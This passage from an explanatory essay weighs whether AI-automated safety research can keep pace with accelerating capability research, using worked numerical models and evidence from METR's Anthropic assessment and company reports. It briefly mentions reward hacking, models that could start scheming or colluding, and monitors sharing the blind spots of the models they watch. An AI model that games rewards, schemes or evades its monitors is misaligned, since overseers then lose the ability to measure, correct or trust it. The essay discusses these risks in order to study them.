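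A critic could argue that the burden of proof falls on the people who want to rely on unaligned AI, since they are taking the new risk. Which choice is safer depends mostly on whether a long pause is possible. The critics think AI labour won't be trustworthy in time, and Carlsmith thinks the world won't pause for long. They could both be right, in which case neither pausing nor relying on AI labour would work.

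*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay replying to MIRI's book on superintelligence, describes a scenario in which 10,000 emulations of the most competent and trustworthy researchers run at ten times human speed. They would do 100,000 researcher-years of work every year, and in a few months they could do far more research than the field has done so far. They might find solutions that nobody has thought of. Their first problem would also be much like the present one, because they would need to align a system only slightly stronger than themselves.

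This is a good argument against inferring too much from slow progress so far. But it assumes the researchers are already trustworthy, and Leahy and colleagues object to that assumption. The disagreement is therefore mainly about AI that can do research on its own and is stronger than today's models but much weaker than a superintelligence. Optimists expect methods developed from today's to be good enough to align it, while pessimists suspect that open-ended, hard-to-check tasks will already bring out the problems they expect from superintelligence.

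### Does safety work compound?

Some critics deny that safety research has a feedback loop like the one in capability research. Capability research produces better researchers, and *The Problem*, MIRI's summary of its views, adds that because AI systems are digital, people or the systems themselves can redesign them quickly, even after deployment. Safety research mostly produces methods and findings, such as better tests for deception, which cannot do further research themselves. Safety researchers get better AI assistants because capability researchers build better models, and capability researchers can use those models too. So the critics expect progress in capability to widen the gap between capability and safety, and they see a halt as the most plausible way for safety to gain an edge.

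Better assistants do come from capability progress. Carlsmith's own account implies this, since the feedback in his safety loop stalls when capability stops advancing. But that doesn't mean the gap between capability and safety must grow. If total AI labour doubles and safety keeps its share, safety labour doubles too. Safety research can benefit from the capability loop without its own source of better assistants, provided that developers give it a fair share of the labour and that the labour produces results people can trust.

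Turning labour into trusted results is the harder condition to meet. If human judgement takes up a fifth of the time in safety work and AI cannot speed that part up, safety work can never go more than five times faster, however good the models get. Capability research has its own bottlenecks, such as computing power, but researchers can check more of its results automatically. Bowkis and colleagues also expect the human part to become harder as agents improve, because stronger agents produce more complicated work and can be misaligned in more ways.

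Contrary to that denial, safety work can compound in one way. Better methods for checking AI research let people rely on more of it, including research on better checking methods. Carlsmith's plan, which is to automate experimental alignment research first, depends on this feedback. The feedback increases the amount of AI labour that people can trust, but does not make the AI more capable. Its strength depends on how well the checking methods work on fuzzy tasks, so whether a safety loop exists depends on the question Bowkis and colleagues raised.

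So far AI has automated only parts of safety research. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes four levels of automation proposed by the researchers Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton. At the first level, people write the overall procedure and AI carries out some of the tasks, as in Anthropic's automated audits of its new models. If companies keep racing each other, this may not be enough for safety research to keep up with capability research, especially once AI does most of the latter. Safety researchers may then have to automate the whole process, from coming up with ideas to running experiments.

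Barak takes a position between the two camps in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*. The graphs sketch his intuitions, so they are only informed opinion. He thinks alignment is improving, but too slowly for the rising stakes. He says nobody has fully solved problems such as dishonesty, vulnerability to deliberate attacks, and reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by cheating.

Barak disagrees with people who conclude that alignment is already good enough for AI to take over the research. He wants researchers to find ways to use more computing power to improve honesty, monitoring and obedience to people's intentions, and to extend alignment from single conversations to systems of very many agents. He says this will take many rounds of experiments, and that AI can assist with them but "will not be a magic bullet".

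He also thinks it would be a mistake to wait for AI to solve the problem, because companies will meanwhile use AI for more and more consequential work, including capability research. A year earlier, in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, he expected no gap between the arrival of expert-level AI researchers and the wide deployment of powerful agents. Without such a gap, automated researchers would not have time to solve the problem before those agents are widely deployed.

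Barak believes that AI has already passed the point where reliable human supervision alone could keep it safe, and that alignment has kept improving anyway, which counts against the gloomier predictions. Developers have managed this partly by using models to monitor other models, which works because current models show no very significant scheming or collusion. He calls this perhaps the most important good news in AI safety so far. But models could start to scheme, and their alignment would then be hard even to measure because they already have a good deal of situational awareness. Bowkis and colleagues would add that a monitor may share the blind spots of the model it watches, and that the measures showing improved alignment are themselves proxies.

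Barak thinks the worst news is that governments and other institutions have failed to prepare for AI, and that this is perhaps the best argument for a pause. But unlike the critics who want alignment solved first, he does not think a pause is feasible, and he is not confident that governments would use the time well.

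## The conditions under which each loop dominates, with worked numbers

Optimists and pessimists disagree partly about quantities, such as how much of safety research AI can speed up and whether each new model takes longer to make safe than the last. Two worked examples with invented numbers show how much depends on these.

### When part of the work stays slow

AI usually speeds up some parts of a job and leaves the rest as slow as before. If a share f of the work goes k times faster, the research speed-up for the whole job is

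1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

If AI makes 90 of 100 days of capability research ten times faster, those 90 days shrink to 9, the other 10 stay the same, and the job takes 19 days, a speed-up of 5.3. If AI makes only 50 of 100 days of safety research ten times faster, the job takes 55 days, a speed-up of 1.8. The lower share for safety reflects the pessimists' view that more of safety research depends on human judgement.

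Suppose that without AI both kinds of research advance by one generation of models a year, and that the safety range is one generation ahead of the capability frontier. With AI, the frontier advances 5.3 generations a year and the range only 1.8, so the lead disappears in about three and a half months. To keep it, the developer would have to slow capability research to about 35% of its possible speed.

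The result is sensitive to f. These variants all keep k at 10:

| Share of capability work sped up | Share of safety work sped up | Speed-ups | How long the lead lasts | Capability speed that keeps the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 5.3 and 1.8 | 3.5 months | 35% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 5.3 and 2.7 | 4.7 months | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 5.3 and 3.6 | 7.1 months | 68% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.7 and 1.8 | 13.6 months | 67% |

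Slowing capability research by lowering its share from 0.9 to 0.7 makes the lead last almost four times as long, while raising the share for safety by the same amount adds only about five weeks. The lead's duration is proportional to its initial size, so a lead of two generations would last seven months.

Better AI makes things worse for safety if it changes only k. With infinitely fast AI, capability research would go ten times faster and safety research only twice as fast, because half the safety work would still take as long as before. The lead would then last six weeks. Safety researchers gain much more from AI that takes over new parts of their work than from AI that does the same parts faster.

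Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied this kind of reasoning to Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He pointed out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the researchers' output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

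### When each step gets shorter

The bottleneck example keeps both speeds constant, but in an accelerating loop each model helps build the next one faster. Suppose successive models take 6, 3 and 1.5 months to build, halving each time, and 4, 2.7 and 1.8 months to make safe, falling by a third each time. Safety researchers need each model's help to work on the next, so they cannot start early, and the developer waits at each step until the new model is safe.

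| Step | Months to build | Months to make safe, falling by a third | Wait | Months to make safe, not falling | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.67 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.78 | 0.28 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 0.44 | 4 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 4 | 3.63 |
| All steps together | 12 | 12 | 2.3 | no limit | no limit |

If safety work speeds up, it stays ahead for the first two steps and falls behind at the third, so someone judging by the first nine months would expect safety to win. From the third step on, the developer has to wait for safety work before releasing each model, but these waits are short, shrink over time, and never total more than about 2.3 months. If safety work does not get faster, it falls behind at the second step, and every later model has to wait too. The waits add up to 30 months by the tenth model, and from the second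 step on the developer can release a model only every four months.

So waiting can be practical even if safety speeds up less than capability, but safety has to keep speeding up. Even that may not be enough. If the time to make a model safe fell by only 10% at each step, the waits would still end but would total 30 months.

The 2.3 months of waiting happen to equal the time safety researchers had to spare at the first two steps. If they could have used that time to prepare for later models, the developer would never have had to wait. This is an argument for doing safety work early when it does not need the next model.

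*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months, but because progress accelerates, the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. A safety team that planned around the average pace would run out of time in the last few months.

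### Harder ideas and more researchers

Whether steps get shorter depends on two opposing forces. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but better AI adds research labour. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked which force would be stronger once AI can do all AI research, if the number of chips stayed the same.

In a toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers it has become twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that needs 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many would fit into eight months. Progress accelerates only if the number of papers needed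 grows by less than a factor of two per doubling, because the number of AI researchers doubles each time.

Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson use one number, r, which is how many times AI software doubles for each doubling of all the research effort ever spent on it. Software includes everything except the chips, such as algorithms, training methods and data. Each doubling of software needs total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and the labour available has doubled, so each doubling takes

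2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1 the time stays the same. At r = 0.7 each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and at r = 3 it takes 37% less time. The halving in the step example corresponds to r = 2 if each new model is a fourfold improvement in software.

Eth and Davidson estimated r from past data by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. The research organisation Epoch AI had estimated r at about 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures include only efficiency gains. Eth and Davidson also allowed for new abilities and improvements made after training, which raised their guess to between 1 and 4.

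They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 to account for computing power. Past researchers had more chips every year, so some of the progress credited to their ideas may have come from running more and bigger experiments. At the bottom of this range each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the top it takes 29% less time. They put the chance of an explosion with a fixed number of chips at 30% to 60%, though they were hesitant to give a number at all. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* added two quantities: how far software is from the limits of what the chips allow, and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel.

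A fizzle can still be fast. If software doubled in the first month and r were 0.7, it would improve about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. Eth and Davidson think this may be similar to today's pace, but it would come at a time when AI could already do all AI research. So safety researchers could fail to keep up even if the capability loop never took off.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) makes the same distinction between speed and acceleration. It defines a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, which is above 1 when a small improvement in AI leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. A company can make fast progress with the number below 1 by spending heavily, or slow progress with it above 1. However much computing power a company has, the time needed to build one model's improvements into the next limits how fast the gains can grow.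 If the number is 2 and a cycle lasts three months, gains can double every three months at best. Adding three months of testing to every cycle would raise that minimum to six months.

### Is the capability loop accelerating now?

A group of economists has tried to measure where the capability loop stands. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which first came out in July, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of people and chips stopped growing. They find that this happens when

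(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on AI capability) > 1.

The return to research plays the same role as r. Each of the three terms is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%.

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithms have become about three times more efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled. They use 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models. The condition then holds only if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive (1/6.5 is about 0.15).

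To see whether this is happening, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. There was no clear evidence that AI was speeding up engineers at the start of this period. Later, Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of the 15% that would have compounded to about ninefold. They also think fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

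This is some evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself over that period, but the evidence is fragile because the threshold depends on the return to research. If the return were 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's range, the threshold would fall to about 8% and a true 9% would pass it. If the return were 0.5, the threshold would be about 30%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

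Companies need computing power to run AI researchers, test their ideas and train the next model. Cunningham and colleagues show that if companies have to buy computing power to run AI researchers, the effect of capability on research effort equals γ times the share of research spending that goes on running them, where γ is how much a gain in capability is worth compared with running more copies. Estimates from a 2023 study put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, companies would have to spend about half their research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. At 0.15, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. Because the estimates of γ are old, this is a rough check at best.

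More AI labour also helps less if experiments become the bottleneck. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well research labour can substitute for computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. Eth and Davidson give reasons to think that AI researchers could work around a shortage of computing power. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power.

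Training time could also slow the loop. If each training run takes 90% as long as the last and the first takes two months, infinitely many runs would take 20 months in total. At 75%, they would take 8 months. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

### The same quantities for safety research

The arithmetic for safety research is the same, except that the two growth rates may differ. The time it takes to make each model safe changes by a factor of

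(growth in safety work needed) / (growth in labour available for it).

Suppose each new generation provides four times as much research labour. If the work to build the next model doubles, building time halves, as in the step example. If the work to make it safe grows by a factor of about 2.7, safety time falls by a third. If that work grows fourfold, safety time stays the same, and if it grows fivefold, safety time rises by 25% per generation. An increase in the growth of safety work from 2.7-fold to fourfold per generation is therefore enough to turn a short wait into an endless one.

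No comparable estimates exist for safety, which makes safety the weakest part of any forecast. Eth and Davidson could measure how much less computing power a program needs to reach the same score, but there is no agreed score for how safe a model of a given capability is. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests how companies could find out whether AI helps safety teams as much as it helps other teams. Testing AI on both safety and other research and surveying staff would take fairly little work. Randomised trials would take much more but give better evidence.

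Progress in safety may also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case where AI improves only one of two algorithms that a system needs. If their costs add up, then

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂,

where A is the efficiency of the whole system, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of its parts. However much AI improves A₂, A can never exceed A₁. This is the bottleneck formula again. If AI makes measurable safety work almost free while people still have to do the fuzzy tasks, safety research will speed up impressively for a while and then stall. The same could happen to capability research, and Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to give the biggest boosts wherever results are cheap to check.

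They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter elsewhere. Narrow capabilities can accelerate without any gain in broad ones, and they think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It could be bad for safety research, because the capability loop could speed up without producing AI with good enough judgement for fuzzy safety tasks. But dangers that require broad abilities might then arrive later too.

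Computing power is the quantity developers control most directly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a company that gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research, and 45% to serving customers. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so four times as many chips only double the pace. Holding capability research at 35% of its speed, as in the bottleneck example, would therefore mean cutting its share from 50% to about 6%. If safety research followed the same rule, the developer could instead raise the safety share from 5% to about 42%, which would leave only 8% for customers. A later section considers who might make developers accept such a large change.

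A shortage of computing power could also help safety, because it would slow capability research more than alignment research. Carlsmith argues that many alignment experiments need fewer chips than capability experiments. In the bottleneck example, the shortage would lower f for capability work, and the lead would last much longer.

### How the two loops affect each other

The examples so far treat the two loops as separate, but each affects the other in ways that can change the result.

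Safety researchers can use only models within the safety range, because the safety loop requires safe access. As long as the range is ahead of the frontier, they have the same help as capability researchers. Once the range falls behind, capability researchers have better AI, and the gap between the range and the frontier grows faster.

Suppose the developer in the step example never waits. Safety researchers finish work on the third model about a week after it appears, since they started when the second was ready. By the time they have made the fourth model safe, the developer has built the eighth. The researchers used the third model to work on the fourth, while the capability team used the seventh to build the eighth. The safety team finishes making the eighth model safe in about month 14 whether or not the developer waits, so running ahead just means the developer spends about two months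 with an eighth model that nobody knows how to make safe.

So it matters a great deal whether the developer acts at the first sign of trouble. In the step example, the first wait is about eight days, but a developer that lets the gap grow will later have to pause for much longer, with stronger models already running. It could also keep models beyond the safety range out of capability research, which would remove the advantage but amount to waiting. Thoroughly checked work from untrusted models, which Carlsmith would accept as a stopgap, could weaken the effect.

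Safety results can also speed up capability research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came partly from alignment research. Eth and Davidson count it among the big advances in what language models can do because it turned programs that imitate internet text into useful assistants.

Suppose each generation of safety progress also brings capability forward by a fraction h of a generation. In the bottleneck example, with h = 0.2 the lead would last about 3.2 months instead of 3.5. Each extra generation of safety progress would still add 0.8 of a generation to the lead, so the work would be worth doing. It would stop helping only if h reached 1, which seems unlikely for most safety research.

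The case is less clear if the capability loop is accelerating, because an early gain grows over time. If the loop multiplied that 0.2 by five before the danger period, the capability gain would cancel the whole benefit, unless safety progress had also grown. Safety researchers therefore have a reason to favour work that does little for capability, such as tests for deception, and perhaps to be careful about what they publish while models are still weak. This risk is a poor reason to do less safety work overall, since capability researchers would keep going anyway.

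Burtsev's mathematics shows how two fields could accelerate together even if neither would alone. His model is of AI companies that learn from one another, but it applies equally to two kinds of research. Suppose capability research has a reproduction number of 0.8 and safety research 0.5, so that gains in either would die out. If each also passes on gains of 0.4 to the other, the combined number is

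0.65 + √(0.15² + 0.4²) ≈ 1.08,

and gains grow from one cycle to the next. In this case safety work would help to start the acceleration that it then has to keep up with, though safety would also benefit from the faster progress. That benefit depends on safe access, so if the safety range falls behind, capability research may keep gaining from safety results after safety research can no longer use the newest models.

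### What decides the outcome

Whether the safety loop can keep pace depends on these quantities:

- **The lead at the start.** This is how far the safety range is ahead of the frontier when AI begins to do most of the research.
- **The share of each kind of work that AI speeds up.** Once AI is much faster than people, the share matters more than the speed.
- **How much harder each step gets.** Safety time shrinks only if the work needed for each new model grows more slowly than the labour available for it.
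- **Computing power.** What matters is how much each kind of research gets, and how well extra AI labour can make up for too little of it.
- **The shortest possible cycle.** Training and testing put a floor under the time between models, and developers can raise it.
- **The help that safety researchers can safely use.** If they are limited to older models, a small gap can become a large one.
- **Spillover.** Safety results that also speed up capability reduce the benefit of safety work, and could cancel it if the capability loop is accelerating.
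- **Willingness to wait.** In the step example, eight days at the third step are enough to keep the third model within the safety range, but only if the developer actually stops.

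## How fast the capability loop is turning

Most of these quantities are hard to measure. The best evidence is about how much faster AI companies are improving their models than before, and how much of the speedup comes from AI. Outside researchers have worked inside Anthropic to study both questions.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff studied Anthropic from the inside. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's blog summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models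 for free.

METR measured progress by how Anthropic's models scored on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends a good deal on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says that last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR concludes overall that progress is about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

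A second measure gives a similar result. Anthropic wrote in June that the length of the tasks AI models can complete on their own had been doubling about every four months, whereas it had previously doubled every seven months. That is about 1.75 times as fast.

Part of the rise may be a single jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post, redrew METR's chart without Anthropic's Sonnet models. A jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fitted the data quite well. METR's assessment gives reasons to reject a jump alone, but a jump combined with a steeper slope is harder to rule out. The difference matters for forecasts because a new class of model raises the score once, while faster research keeps raising it.

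Readers can't check much of this themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticising the redactions could affect METR's future access to companies.

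### How much of the gain comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It calls this estimate substantially uncertain, and there is no published calculation behind it. Progress could also have sped up because Anthropic used more computing power, hired more people or had better ideas. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power is not the explanation, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Outsiders would need the redacted estimates to retrace the rest of its reasoning.

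One such factor could be a new kind of model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method can speed up progress for a while even if AI does none of the research.

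METR's two figures give a rough estimate of how much AI speeds up research. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then progress would be about 1.2 times as fast without the additional AI help. AI therefore makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The same calculation gives 1.2 if the overall figure is 1.3, and 2.1 if it is 3. All three speed-ups are well below the 5.3 assumed for capability research in the bottleneck example, so that example describes a later stage of automation than today's.

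This small speed-up may grow. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. According to Lorica's (2026) summary of the assessment in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

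### The break in OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI has published a different measure, which suggests a much larger change. Companies first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning to make it better at particular tasks. Pretraining loss measures how poorly the model predicts text, so lower is better, and perplexity is the same measure on another scale. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's record in November 2026. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in pretraining is key to understanding progress in AI overall.

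*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the log perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training. Log perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

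This does not show that AI made OpenAI's research seven times faster. Another forum user, gw (2026), offers an explanation in *gw's Shortform* that needs no AI help. On this account, after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, OpenAI fixed the problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used computing power it had not yet exploited. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw does not claim the explanation is definitely true, but considers it the one that other explanations must improve on. It fits the timing well, and the steep part of the record covers less than a year.

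A faster fall in loss has also not produced an equally large jump in what models can do, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index and a similar index. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens, the pieces of text they write. If so, a model could become much better at predicting text without gaining as much on tests where it can write out its reasoning. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports.

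Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning is the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. He published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, and calls loss an excellent research tool that is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

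The record is good evidence that pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence about the capability loop. A sudden jump caused by people can still be dangerous, because safety researchers have just as little time to prepare.

### What AI agents can do inside the companies

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In September 2026, it announced that it had reached the goal by its own measurements. Its researchers were using coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and their use was growing faster than that of other teams at the company. They were writing code faster and running more experiments.

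In November, OpenAI published a second report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, on how uneven the agents' abilities are. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). The "intern" therefore still depends heavily on its human directors, even on tasks much shorter than a few days.

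Researchers can make up for a low success rate by running an agent several times. If attempts were independent, two tries at a 46% success rate would produce at least one success 71% of the time. But someone still has to recognise which attempt succeeded, and an agent that fails because it misunderstands the task will probably fail the same way again. Repetition helps most when an automatic test can pick out the good result.

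Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster.

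Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. The comparison between models is more informative. In less than a year, Claude went from slightly below a skilled person to far above one on a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score. Success on such a task may be weak evidence of ability to do frontier research. METR (2026) thinks agents could plausibly solve many "textbook" or "toy" problems without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms that leading companies use.

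Anthropic also tried to measure research judgement. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

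These were moments when the human choice was known to be poor. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The trend is upward, but such a model would be more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement for the researcher. The judge was also a version of Claude and may share the biases of the models it judged.

### Why activity is not the same as progress

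Anthropic's merged code has risen eightfold, and Claude writes most of it. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates its true gain in productivity, for three reasons that apply to most measures of activity.

Some of the extra work is less valuable than the work it is compared with. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic would never have assigned anyone to make them. They are useful, but less valuable than four years of an engineer's work on the most important problems.

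Some AI-written code is not good enough to use. For a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of several software projects reviewed code changes written by recent agents. All the changes had passed the automatic tests, but the maintainers would have rejected about half. Anthropic's staff are divided on the quality of Claude's code, though many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good.

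Finally, a gain in one part of the work may make little difference to the whole. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, made a central piece of Gemini's training software 23% faster, but this cut total training time by only 1%. At Anthropic, the bottleneck has moved to human review, because Claude writes code faster than people can read it.

Agent use is an even weaker measure, because it counts only what goes into research. Some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. This shows that they and the company think the agents are worth having, but a researcher can spend a lot on experiments that produce nothing useful. OpenAI warned in September that overall progress would probably grow more slowly than its measures of code and experiments.

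One could instead ask researchers how much AI helps them. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 researchers about Mythos Preview. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this would literally mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI tools if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour. The post argues that this is very unlikely. Anthropic also expects the true gain in March was somewhat lower.

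People find it hard to judge how much AI helps their work. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much faster they finish tasks with AI and, separately, how much more their work is worth to them, their team or their managers. They put the gain in speed at about three times but the gain in value at only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because people also use AI to quickly do tasks they would otherwise have skipped. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, it found that the results provided little evidence about the risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were poorly framed.

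A randomised trial would avoid these problems, but it has become hard to run. METR's trial with data from February to June 2025 found that AI tools made experienced software developers about 20% slower. METR began a larger trial with newer tools that August, but more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial probably missed some of those who gained the most (METR, 2026). METR concluded that the larger trial's results were unreliable. The 2025 slowdown is now a poor guide to the effect of current models.

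Even if the fourfold gain for researchers is accurate, AI progress would not be four times faster, because research also needs computing power for experiments. In its documentation for Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that the model's effect on the overall speed of research and development was well short of a doubling. Both figures can be true. If progress grew with the square root of research labour while the number of chips stayed the same, four times the labour would double the pace. The square root is only an illustration, but it shows how staff could honestly report large gains while their company's models improve about twice as fast as before.

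### A check against public discoveries

If AI were speeding up research in general, there should be signs of it outside the companies too. For METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush had AI agents collect records of discoveries over time in computer security, mathematics and algorithms, then looked for changes in the trend around January 2026.

Security showed the clearest change. The maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much internet traffic, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. For cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, the number rose from 9 in 2025 to 36 by late June 2026. Many of the new cURL flaws were minor, and the number of vulnerabilities attackers exploited grew much more slowly than the number found.

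Mathematics research had sped up somewhat. Researchers posted about twice as many combinatorics papers in July 2026 as in January, and AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists of open questions. Cunningham and Rush called this weak evidence, because such lists are short and nobody knows how to weigh one solution against another.

The third area is closest to the capability loop, and it showed no clear acceleration. None of seven long-running records of algorithmic improvement had accelerated as sharply as the security data. One tracks a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Five of the improvements came from AI, but they made up a fairly small share of the total.

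One of the seven soon changed completely. The number of steps needed to multiply two large grids of numbers grows with their size, at a rate set by an exponent that mathematicians had studied for decades. Between 2010 and 2024, six human improvements lowered the best known exponent from 2.3737 to 2.3713. In October 2026, OpenAI published a much faster method found by its AI, and in November it published an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4 (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). The result concerns extremely large grids and may not help actual training runs. But three months earlier there had been no sign of AI progress on this question, so a flat public record is weak evidence about what will happen next.

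Public records also omit what companies keep private. Cunningham and Rush think it quite plausible that AI companies are finding more efficient algorithms at a growing rate without disclosing them. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic is consistent with this but can't confirm it. Cunningham and Rush also suggest that people may have spent more on AI in some fields than in others, or that some problems suit language models better.

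### No such measure exists for safety research

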